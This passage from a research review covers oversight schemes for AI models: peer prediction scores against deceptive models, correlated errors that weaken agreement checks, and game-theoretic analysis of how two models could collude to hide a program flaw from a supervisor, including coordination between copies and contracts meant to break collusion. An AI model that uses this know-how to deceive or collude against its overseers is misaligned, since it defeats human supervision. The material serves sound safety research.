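Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror, the target to a defendant and the source to an informant. A juror who can work out the case alone learns little from the informant. A juror who can't has to rely on the informant, so an honest informant helps a lot and a dishonest one does a lot of harm, which widens the gap between their scores.

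The researchers saw a similar pattern in a further test with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants from three different model families. This test addressed the objection that honest answers may have scored well only because they resembled each other and outnumbered the deceptive ones. The pattern also appeared with MisleadLM, a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback rather than being told to lie.

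### Where the scores go wrong

Identifying correct answers is a different task from detecting deliberate deception, and the results for it are mixed. Qiu and colleagues found that the correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 in biology and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. The method also works better against deception in science and mathematics, which they tentatively attribute to models' priors differing less there. If so, the method is weakest in subjects where models start with different beliefs, and a supervisor may not know in advance which subjects those are.

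The choice of expert matters as much as the subject. This table shows how closely scores for individual answers tracked whether those answers were correct:

| Size of the expert or judge | Correlation for peer prediction | Correlation for a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion parameters | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

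The correlations are low partly because each answer was either right or wrong, while the scores could take any value, but this doesn't explain why some correlations are negative. With the 7-billion-parameter expert, a supervisor who preferred higher-scoring answers would have tended to choose wrong ones, and would have done much better by using a model of that size as a judge. A strong expert may already expect the correct answer, so a correct source adds little to its predictions, while a source that makes a common mistake can help it predict the same mistake in others.

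Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several experts on tasks with known answers and keeping the best. This is sensible, but it requires some ground truth to start with, and it assumes that the expert that does best on those tasks will also do best on tasks nobody can check.

The results also depend on how many participants lie. In a test with four copies of Llama 3.1 8B and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the expert's scores favoured the honest copies when one copy was deceptive, but favoured the deceptive copies when two or three were.

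A smaller expert, with 0.36 billion parameters, did better and still favoured honest copies when two of the four were deceptive. When three were deceptive, the results varied between comparisons. But even against that deceptive majority, a copy scored higher overall for honesty than the same copy would have scored for deception. Qiu and colleagues don't claim to have solved collusion, and their theorems cover only lies that one model tells alone.

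### Only two participants

Tests with one honest and one deceptive participant are the closest to the two-model case. Qiu and colleagues ran them with all 36 combinations of six experts and six participant models. In each, the two participants were the same model with different instructions. The honest one scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the combination, with a simple average of 68%. It did clearly better than chance in 34 of the 36 combinations.

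| Expert | Average share of questions on which the honest model scored higher |
|---|---|
| SmolLM 0.36B | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% |

A supervisor who trusted the higher-scoring model would therefore be right roughly twice as often as wrong. Size doesn't explain these results very well, since one of the two largest experts did best and the other was among the worst. The advantage of a weak expert is less clear with two participants than in the larger groups.

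Even an average of 68% is surprising, because under the version of the score used in the proofs, a perfectly consistent expert would have produced a tie every time. Suppose A says "flaw" about half of all programs, B says it about a fifth, and both say it about 15%. Hearing "flaw" from A raises the probability that B will say it from 20% to 30%. Hearing it from B raises the probability that A will say it from 50% to 75%. Both probabilities rise by a factor of 1.5, so A and B each score ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Their scores are equal for any pair of answers, whether or not one is a lie.

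The honest model's lead therefore seems to come from the experts' inconsistencies. Qiu and colleagues observe that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while a wrong answer is little help in predicting the right one. A weak expert may be able to make the first inference but not the second. This asymmetry can be useful, but it depends on the particular experts, and the theorems don't guarantee it.

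The tie is consistent with the first theorem, which compares A's score for honesty with what A would have scored by lying. A developer who trains A with the score relies on that comparison, while ranking A against B depends on the difference between their scores. The score could therefore give both models a good reason to be honest and still be useless for telling which of them was lying. It could also rank today's models correctly, because they aren't trying to exploit it, and stop working once developers used it as a reward.

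### Three models marking one answer

In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) let models adjust their behaviour to raise a peer prediction score. One model, the generator, answers multiple-choice questions. Three others, the discriminators, each say whether its answer is correct. The discriminators earn Kong's determinant score for every pair they form, and the generator earns a reward for matching the majority verdict.

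The three discriminators were different models with about 7 billion parameters each. They went through ten rounds of adjustment on batches of eight questions. The procedure changed the probability that each discriminator would call an answer correct, but not the models' weights. The majority's answers were then more accurate than those from any of the four alternative methods:

| Test | Best single discriminator beforehand | Best alternative method | Peer Elicitation Games |
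|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 90.4% | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 82.9% | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU (many academic subjects) | 62.7% | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 17.4% | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The improvement on MMLU is large. On GPQA, the final accuracy is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the gain there doesn't mean much. The weaker discriminators improved the most. On MMLU, one rose from 42% to 69%, and all three ended within a percentage point of one another.

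Some of that may have come from the models agreeing more, regardless of which score led them to agree. One of the alternative methods rewarded a generator and a single discriminator for agreeing, but none rewarded three discriminators for simple agreement. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much the determinant score contributed.

The experiment also began with models that were trying to answer correctly. Chen and colleagues' proof that the discriminators converge on honesty assumes that they stay close to a truthful starting point. This is a reasonable way to use the determinant score, which would otherwise reward swapped answers as much as honest ones. But none of the discriminators had a reason to lie, so the experiment shows how honest models can pool what they know. The proof also assumes that the discriminators' errors are independent given the correct answer, which running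 the models separately does not ensure.

### Arguing over a price

Market making is a proposal from 2020 in which one model, the market maker, states a probability and another, the trader, tries to change it. In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) used copies of the same model for both roles. The market maker gives a claim, its reasoning and a probability. The trader then writes an argument meant to change that probability as much as possible, and the market maker reconsiders. The process stops after ten rounds, or earlier if the market maker's last three probabilities are within 0.2 of one another.

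The price should settle once the trader has no argument left that would move it. The trader succeeds by changing the market maker's mind, whereas in the bet on a claim, B profits from any error in A's price. The market maker is therefore effectively a judge, and the trader gains as much from a falsehood as from an equally persuasive truth.

Gho and colleagues tested 16 models on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics, and compared each market maker's final answers with its first ones. The average gains in percentage points were:

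| Model family | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | Questions about justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2.7 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3 | 6.1 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3 | 5.0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |

Individual changes in accuracy ranged from a gain of 20 points to a loss of more than 3, with losses in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. Medium-sized models generally gained the most, perhaps because the smallest couldn't use the arguments and the largest had less room to improve. Gho and colleagues also report that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate.

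The researchers instructed the models in this experiment to act as market maker and trader, but the models didn't earn or lose anything, and no training followed. The researchers assumed that both models acted in good faith, and they acknowledge that a trader rewarded for moving the price might use deceptive arguments. Their results support giving a model a chance to reconsider its answer, but don't show that market incentives make models honest.

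The experiments on language models differ in what they allowed the models to learn:

| Experiment | What changed | Where any dishonesty came from |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, training | The model's weights, using pairs fixed in advance | Earlier training on deceptive answers |
| Qiu and colleagues, ranking | Nothing | Mostly instructions to deceive |
| Chen and colleagues | The probability of each verdict | None introduced |
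| Gho and colleagues | The arguments in the conversation | None introduced |

Only Chen and colleagues' models adjusted repeatedly to raise a peer prediction score, and they started out honest. None of these experiments combines a more profitable answer with many rounds in which to find it, as Gao and colleagues' experiment did.

### An experiment that would settle the question

The models in these experiments are also much less capable than current frontier models. A small model may stay honest because it can't work out which lie would raise its score, while a frontier model could probably find the uninformative equilibrium by reading the rules. A convincing experiment would train two frontier models together, with the peer prediction score as their only reward, and recalculate that score for every new answer. The researchers would need to know the correct answers but keep them out of training.

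They could start some pairs with two honest models, some with one deceptive model, and some with two models trained to tell the same kinds of lies. Other pairs could start honest but earn a small extra reward for one particular answer, such as approving a program. Comparison groups would train on the same questions with a flat reward, a weak judge or an answer key. The flat-reward group is essential because Gao and colleagues' players were most honest when the reward was flat.

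The questions should also contain an irrelevant feature that both models can see, such as whether a program has an even number of lines. If the models learn to base their answers on this feature, their scores will rise while their accuracy falls, as happened when Kenton and colleagues trained a model against a judge alone. If accuracy stays high throughout a long training run, and recovers in pairs of models that started out deceptive, that would be strong evidence for peer prediction.

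The researchers would have to repeat the training process many times, because each run can settle on a different equilibrium. A run counts as one observation of where two models end up, even if it includes a million questions. If 20 out of 20 runs ended with honest models, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. The researchers could then repeat any failed runs while checking 1%, 2% or 5% of answers against the answer key, to find out how much checking is needed to keep the models honest.

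## How much two models' agreement proves when their errors overlap

Two honest models can still agree on a wrong answer if they make the same mistakes. The 94% in the flawed-program example depends on the models erring independently. Independence is doubtful for models that learned from much of the same text, even without deliberate coordination.

### The example with overlapping errors

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show that two things determine how often both models are wrong: each model's error rate and the correlation between their errors. The correlation, ρ, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models are wrong on exactly the same programs. When both models have the same error rate p, the chance that both are wrong is

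p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

In the example p is 0.2, so the chance that both models are wrong is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. Each model is still right 80% of the time, so the chance that both are right rises by the same amount, to 0.64 + 0.16ρ. If ρ is 0.5, both are right on 72% of programs and both are wrong on 12%. They agree on 84%, so an agreed answer is right with probability 0.72 / 0.84, or 85.7%.

| Correlation between errors | Both right | Both wrong | Models agree | Agreed answers that are right |
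|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 4% | 68% | 94.1% |
| 0.25 | 68% | 8% | 76% | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 12% | 84% | 85.7% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 100% | 80% |

If two models' errors are fully correlated, the second model adds nothing to the first. The models also agree more often as their errors overlap more, so a supervisor without an answer key could mistake a worse pair for a better one.

### Programs written separately

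Software engineers faced the problem of overlapping errors decades ago in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output. Some engineers also proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions on many inputs and accepting any output that both produced. Both methods depend on the versions failing independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran them all on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

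If the students' programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to a calculation in the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This actually happened 1,255 times. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, several students tested whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring an angle, but forgot that both 0 and 180 degrees mean that they do. The shared faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so using two universities didn't prevent them.

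Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Of the 158 pairs of programs that came from different tools and both failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many had made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

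Redundancy still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of that 387. A majority vote easily corrects a program that fails alone, though not a fault that two of the three share.

### How alike language models' mistakes are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time when both were wrong, against 13% for random choice. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, which may explain part of the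 difference, but shared errors mislead a supervisor who relies on agreement, whatever their cause.

Agreement should be stronger evidence when there are more than two possible answers. With four options, two models that are each right 80% of the time, err independently and choose wrong answers at random will be right 98% of the time when they agree. If their errors correlate at 0.5 and they pick the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, that falls to 91%.

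More capable models seem to share more of their mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity as

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what independent models of the same accuracy would show. In the flawed-program example, agreement of 84% gives (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.5, the same as the correlation. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern.

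Agreement between better models can still be more reliable than agreement between weaker ones. If two models are each right 95% of the time and their errors correlate at 0.7, they will be right on 96% of the answers they agree on. That is more accurate than the weaker pair, but only about one percentage point better than either model alone. If their errors were independent, the agreed answers would be 99.7% accurate.

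More recent measurements also find a lot of overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2.

For two models with the same correlation, the formula gives 1.4 independent votes. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 91% of those, whereas independent judges who all agreed would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people, so some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

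Models' errors overlap even more in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and reports an average error correlation of 0.77. Some correlation is unavoidable because an unlikely event surprises every forecaster, but the typical figure for people is 0.1 to 0.3.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) found that all 67 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is 5.2% of the problems, whereas a statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, a few mistakes in the answer key would noticeably change the 5.2% figure. The models may have given different wrong answers, but no method of choosing among their answers could have produced the right one.

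Models can also share plain misconceptions. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them.

### Why peer scoring rewards a shared misconception

Peer prediction rewards whatever two models' reports have in common, including mistakes that come from a shared misconception. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule subtracts matches between reports on different programs, but this doesn't remove the reward for shared mistakes. Those mistakes depend on the program, so they mostly produce matches when both reports are about the same one.

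Suppose half of all programs are flawed, and both models misunderstand a certain library. On the 10% of programs that use it, both always give the wrong answer. On the rest, each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. Each model is therefore right on 81% of all programs. Their answers match on all the library programs and 82% of the others, which is 83.8% of all programs. When the models are judging different programs, their answers match 50% of the time. Each model's score is the difference between these two rates, about 0.34.

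Now suppose A learns how the library works and reports what it finds. Its accuracy rises from 81% to 91%, but it no longer matches B on any library program, so its score falls from 0.34 to 0.24. If B did the same at the same time, both scores would stay at 0.34. The score therefore does not reward the models for correcting a shared misconception, and it penalises whichever model corrects it first.

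Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without an answer key or further assumptions, no score based on the reports alone can distinguish a mistake that both models make consistently from agreement on the truth. Adding a judge model doesn't help if it has the same misconception. Kim and colleagues found that model judges mark wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake themselves. Goel and colleagues found that nine model judges all favoured models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy.

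### How much a different partner helps

Pairing models that are less alike is the obvious remedy. Two copies of one model are the worst choice. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed results from an experiment that asked GPT-4.1 each graduate-level science question 50 times. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of the attempts gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

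Using different developers lowers the correlation, but not by much. The last column of this table shows what each change would do for the two models in the flawed-program example:

| Study | Same family | Different families | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.26 | 87.7% → 89.3% |
| Chen, easier questions | 0.53 | 0.46 | 85.3% → 86.3% |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 | 87.1% → 87.4% |
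| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 | 86.5% → 87.3% |

Gorbett and colleagues took their figures from simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity, rather than from its written answers. The share of false claims that both classifiers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% when the models came from different families, and with a second type of classifier it rose slightly. They conclude that accuracy matters more than family. The example supports this: at a correlation of 0.5, raising both models' accuracy from 80% to 90% makes agreed answers 94% reliable, about the same as keeping accuracy at 80% and eliminating the correlation.

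A supervisor can't assume that two models that err independently on one kind of task will do so on another. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors on 62 tasks, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. But in Kohli's experiment, Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation of any pair, at 0.60. The two studies used different tasks and may also have used different versions of the models.

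Changing the instructions doesn't seem to reduce the overlap in models' errors. Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the possible answers and made the models' output more random, and the correlation stayed between 0.39 and 0.40. Asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. A different architecture may not be enough either, according to a preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues.

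In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) offer a way to choose partner models without an answer key. They collected 38 models' responses to open-ended prompts and used a compression program to measure how differently each pair structured its text. Pairs that differed more shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. When they used the measure to pick groups of five, majority votes gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups. This is a useful gain for a method that takes little compute, but about nine in ten of the errors remain.

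Giving the models different evidence may do more, although none of these experiments tested it. One model could read the program's code while the other ran it on test inputs. A misunderstanding about a library would then affect the first model's report but not whether the program crashed. This could help even if the second model were less accurate. If it is right 70% of the time and errs independently of a model that is right 80% of the time, the answers they agree on are right 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06), or 90% of the time. For two 80% models whose errors have a correlation of 0.39, the figure is 87%. However, the models with different evidence would agree on 62% of programs instead of 80%, so the supervisor would have to settle more of them another way. Both models could also still misread what the program is supposed to do in the same way.

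### Testing a particular pair

The most direct test is to grade a random sample of the answers on which the two models agree. The supervisor first decides what error rate among these answers is acceptable, then checks whether the pair meets it. In the flawed-program example, a sample of 200 agreed answers should contain about 12 errors if the models err independently and 29 if the correlation is 0.5, so a sample of that size will usually distinguish the two cases. Kohli's estimates also stabilized at around 200 graded items. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of agreed answers are wrong, the supervisor would need to grade about 300 and find no errors.

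An average can hide the misconception about the library, so the supervisor should test each important kind of question separately. It should also grade "flaw" and "no flaw" agreements separately, since missing a flaw may do far more harm than raising a false alarm. It should repeat the test after any training that rewards the models for agreeing, because that training could make their errors overlap more.

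All of this requires known answers to questions like the ones the supervisor cares about. Researchers could plant flaws in programs and see which ones both models miss, though planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. For forecasts, they can wait for the outcomes. Where neither is possible, Gorbett and colleagues' consistency check can still catch some shared errors. The supervisor asks each model separately whether it accepts "this program has a flaw" and whether it accepts "this program has no flaw". Exactly one of these claims is true, so if both models accept both, they share an error.

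On three sets of questions, Gorbett and colleagues found that 8–37% of the claims a typical pair of models both accepted were false. The check could prove that at least 2–11% were false. The check can therefore show that a pair isn't independent enough, but passing it proves little, because two models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one will always pass.

Even with perfect grading, sampling can't establish that shared errors are extremely rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, made this argument about programs that must almost never fail. A supervisor who could tolerate only one error per million agreed answers would have to grade about three million of them without finding an error.

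## Can collusion between the two models be prevented?

Two models that make different mistakes may still agree on a wrong answer because both gain from it. The proofs behind peer prediction and coupled rewards cover only cases where one model lies on its own. Eric Drexler and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about whether a supervisor can also stop AI systems from lying together.

### Drexler's six conditions

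Drexler doesn't claim that AI systems never collude. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists six conditions that make collusion easier and the six opposite conditions that make it harder. The last column of this table applies them to a protocol with two models:

| Easier | Harder | With two models |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Many actors | As few as possible |
| Collusion works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins it | Either model can ruin it |
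| Similar actors | Diverse actors with opposed goals | Depends on which models the supervisor picks |
| Free communication | A few narrow channels | The supervisor controls the channels |
| Repeated play with visible actions | Single decisions that others can't see | The supervisor can wipe memories between questions |
| Everyone knows all of this | Actors don't know their circumstances | Hard to keep from a well-read model |

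Drexler argues that good engineering leads to the middle column anyway. A developer who wants reliable answers will have several different systems make proposals and others criticise them. Each system will handle one problem at a time and see only the information it needs. Any one critic might then expose a deception.

Adding critics makes a shared lie much more likely to be exposed if the critics decide independently. If each has a 10% chance of exposing the lie, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two critics and 88% with twenty. But if the twenty are copies that all decide alike, the chance is still 10%.

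A lone critic's objection also helps only if the supervisor believes it. If nineteen systems report that a program is sound and one reports a flaw, the supervisor needs a way to find out which is right. An ensemble therefore works best on questions where a lone critic can point to something the supervisor can check.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In an online exchange with Drexler, Yudkowsky argued that if twenty systems much smarter than people would all do better by cooperating, they will probably find a way, perhaps one that no person has thought of. In one possibility he described, each system simulates a range of minds the others might have and cooperates if enough of those minds would cooperate in return. People would be left out of such a deal because they can't predict the systems well enough to take part.

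The systems could collude without sharing a goal. Suppose two of them each want sole control of some resource, and a supervisor will shut both down unless they help each other. Each values controlling the resource at 1 and any other outcome at 0. If they cooperate and then toss a coin for the resource, each expects 0.5 instead of 0, so both gain from a deal. They would have nothing to gain only if each valued the other's success at −1, which would make the coin toss worth 0 on average. Yudkowsky accepts that two systems with exactly opposite goals might betray each other, but thinks current training methods are far too imprecise to produce such a pair.

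Yudkowsky also objects to making AI systems police each other. Systems that look for deception in one another have to think about minds and deception, and he would feel safer with a system that never thought about either.

Drexler replied that dismissing a promising approach would require something like a theorem, and that general remarks about smart entities fall well short of that. He claims only that *some* arrangements resist collusion, so finding one that fails doesn't refute him. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a formal proof either way. He concedes that fairly weak systems might fail to cooperate with each other, but doubts that they could protect the world from the stronger systems that would follow. Drexler thinks they could, by helping people design and test defences.

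Drexler and Yudkowsky could both be right about different arrangements. David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad, takes this position in a comment on his post *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He finds Drexler convincing about large, carefully designed ensembles, but sides with Yudkowsky on unconstrained games between two players, such as debate. He thinks the chance of collusion in such games "probably converges toward 1 as capabilities get more superintelligent". He doesn't defend the distinction at length, but it fits Drexler's first condition, which no two-model protocol meets.

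### Why opposed rewards are not enough

The obvious way to set two models against each other is a zero-sum reward, where one gains s and the other loses s. The supervisor controls s, but the models may also care about something else. Let v be an outside benefit that both value, and let k be the weight they put on it. Model 1 then gets s + kv and model 2 gets −s + kv, so together they get

(s + kv) + (−s + kv) = 2kv.

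The contest over s cancels out, and any k above 0 gives the two models something to gain by colluding. The supervisor may not know what k or v is, or that either exists.

For example, two models find a flaw in a program, and both would like the company to release it. If either reports the flaw, the supervisor can confirm it and will block the release. A model that reports a flaw the other has hidden gains 1, and the other loses 1. If both hide it, the company releases the program, which is worth k to each model. The table shows A's payoff first:

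| | B reports the flaw | B hides it |
|---|---|---|
| A reports the flaw | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| A hides it | −1, 1 | k, k |

If k is between 0 and 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each model does better by reporting, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both hid the flaw.

The programmer George Hotz and Yudkowsky debated, among other things, whether superintelligent systems would cooperate in a single round of this game. In *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), Hotz says they would not, because each would try to persuade the other to cooperate and then betray it, so both would end up worse off. Yudkowsky thinks they would find a way to cooperate.

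Repeated play makes cooperation possible even for players who reason as Hotz expects. Let T be the payoff from betraying a partner, R the payoff when both collude and P the payoff when neither does. Let δ be a model's patience, meaning the value it puts on a payoff in the next round as a share of the same payoff now. If a betrayal ends the collusion for good, a model compares R in every round with T once and P afterwards:

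R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ), which gives δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

In the flaw example, T is 1, R is k and P is 0, so collusion can last if the models' patience, δ, is at least 1 − k. That minimum is 0.5 when k is 0.5, 0.9 when k is 0.1, and 0.99 when k is 0.01. If the models discount the future only because the game might end, a patience of 0.9 corresponds to an average of ten rounds, and 0.99 to a hundred.

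Raising the prize for exposing a partner from 1 to 10 increases the patience that collusion requires from 0.9 to 0.99 when k is 0.1, but no finite prize rules out collusion between models that expect to keep meeting indefinitely. Telling the models which round is the last is more effective, because a self-interested model has no future collusion to protect in that round and will betray its partner. Both models can foresee this, so they also have no reason to collude in the round before, and so on back to the first. A model that remembers nothing of earlier rounds also can't punish a betrayal.

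Spot checks can remove the incentive to collude. If the supervisor checks 2% of programs and deducts 10 from each model that hid a flaw, hiding it together benefits them only if k is above 0.2.

### Copies and similar reasoners

Two copies of one model may be able to collude without any history of interaction. Because they run the same program on the same instructions, they will usually make the same choice. A copy that takes this into account may decide that the only realistic outcomes are both reporting the flaw or both hiding it, and that both hiding it is better.

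Let m be the chance that B makes the same choice as A. If A treats its own choice as evidence about B's, it expects mk − (1 − m) from hiding the flaw and 1 − m from reporting it. Hiding looks better when

m > 2 / (2 + k).

With k at 0.1, the copies would have to match more than 95% of the time. With k at 0.5, 80% would be enough.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since A's choice doesn't cause B's. Training may also discourage it, because standard methods reward each copy for its own report while treating the other's as fixed, so reporting always scores higher. But a model could pick up the argument elsewhere and apply it after training, or in situations that training didn't cover.

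*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* extends the argument to systems that aren't copies. Biases differ between thinkers, but good reasoning depends on how the world is, so better reasoners should become more alike. If that is right, pairing models from different developers will protect a supervisor less as the models improve. The weak point is the step from similar reasoning to similar choices, since two excellent chess players reason alike and still try to beat each other.

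There is some evidence that similar models coordinate without talking. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) cites an experiment by Aharon and others in which models from the same family converged on the same choice more often than models from different families. Researchers have also shown that language models can coordinate covertly while they communicate, so a supervisor who reads their messages and sees nothing wrong can't rule out collusion.

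Drexler accepts that copies of the same model are a special problem and recommends treating them as one source of information for some purposes. He also points out that a supervisor can save a model's state and rerun it many times under different conditions. A model that can't tell which run is real risks being caught whenever it deceives.

### Giving one model a reason to tell

Economists ran into the problem of collusive equilibria in the 1980s, while working out how to pay managers with private information. *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents* (Glover, 2012) explains that the best contract for the employer typically has a second equilibrium. In one model, each of two managers knows whether their own costs are high or low. The employer wants both to be honest, but both are better off if they always act as though their costs were high. Joel Demski and David Sappington suggested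 in 1984 that the employer make honesty one manager's best strategy whatever the other does, although this costs the employer money.

Ma, Moore and Turnbull (1988), in *Stopping Agents from "Cheating"*, found a way to prevent collusion at no cost. The employer offers one manager a range of extra options that are attractive only if the other manager is cheating. Nobody uses these options in equilibrium, but offering them makes honesty the only equilibrium.

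We can try the same idea on the matching rule. In the flawed-program example, honest models earn 0.68 on average under that rule, while two that always say "no flaw" earn 1. Suppose A can now bet on B's report instead of making its own. If A bets, it gains 1.2 when B says "no flaw" and loses 1 when B says "flaw", while B gets 1 for saying "flaw" and nothing for saying "no flaw".

Suppose A can bet that B will say "no flaw", winning 1.2 if right and losing 1 if wrong. If B is honest, the bet is worth at most 0.68 × 1.2 − 0.32 × 1 = 0.50 to A, so A prefers to report honestly. If B always says "no flaw", the bet is worth 1.2, so A takes it. B then does better by saying "flaw", so the collusion is no longer an equilibrium. A matching bet on "flaw" has the same effect on models that always say "flaw".

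The bets have three weaknesses:

- An equilibrium remains in which both models answer at random, as Waggoner and Chen's theorem about finite lists of reports implies. However, it pays only 0.5, less than honesty.
- A takes the bet whenever it can predict B's report with more than 83% confidence. Two honest models that are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of programs, so A would bet against an honest partner. The supervisor must know how often honest models would agree.
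- In repeated play, T is 1.2, R is 1 and P is 0.68, so a patience of just 0.38 is enough to keep A from betting. A bet that pays 10 or costs 30 raises this to 0.97.

Ma, Moore and Turnbull avoid the first weakness by offering a continuous range of options. Glover repeats Matthew Jackson's criticism of nearly all such schemes of the time. These schemes often work because the informer has no best option, as another is always slightly better, and it's unclear what real people would do then. Glover's own scheme lets managers confess to their own misconduct instead of informing on a colleague. It needs fewer options and weaker assumptions about how people reason, and it comes as close to the intended result as the employer likes.

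Ma (1988) shows that schemes with several stages can also leave a single equilibrium, and that if the agents can observe one another's actions, the employer can do as well as if it had observed them itself. This is encouraging for a supervisor whose models can read each other's work. But all these results concern equilibria, in which each agent acts in its own interest. If two models can keep a promise to each other, neither will use the options these schemes give them.

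### Paying one cloud to betray the other

In *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017) designed contracts that work even when the parties can enforce promises to each other. As in Kong, Peikert and colleagues' scheme for two servers, the client compares the results from two cloud companies and calls in a referee if something looks wrong. Here the referee is a trusted third party that reruns the program for a fee.

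Their first contract, the Prisoner's contract, requires a deposit from each cloud. In this example, each cloud earns 10 for the job, running the program costs it 4, the deposit is 40 and the third party charges 25. If the results differ, the cheat loses its deposit, and the honest cloud gets what is left of it after the third party's fee. Cloud A's payoffs are:

| | B runs the program | B sends the agreed false result |
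|---|---|---|
| A runs the program | 6 | 21 |
| A sends the false result | −40 | 10 |

Running the program is always better, so the clouds are honest even though both would earn more by colluding.

The clouds can respond with a secret agreement of their own, which Dong and colleagues call the Colluder's contract. The ringleader pays the other cloud, the follower, a bribe of 2, and each puts up a second deposit of 60, which it forfeits if it doesn't send the false result. The follower now gets 12 by colluding and loses 39 by running the program honestly.

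The client could offer a bigger reward for honesty, but the clouds could answer with a bigger deposit. Dong and colleagues escape this cycle with a third contract, the Traitor's contract, which forgives the first cloud to report the collusion. The traitor still sends the false result, so it keeps its side deposit, and secretly gives the client the true one. The client calls in the third party, which finds that both results were false. Both clouds lose 40, but the client pays the traitor 65. After the cost of running the program and the bribe, the traitor ends up with

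−40 + 65 − 4 + 2 = 23.

That is more than the 12 it would get by staying loyal. The ringleader ends up with −42. Each cloud can foresee this, so neither proposes a deal, and in equilibrium the client never needs the third party.

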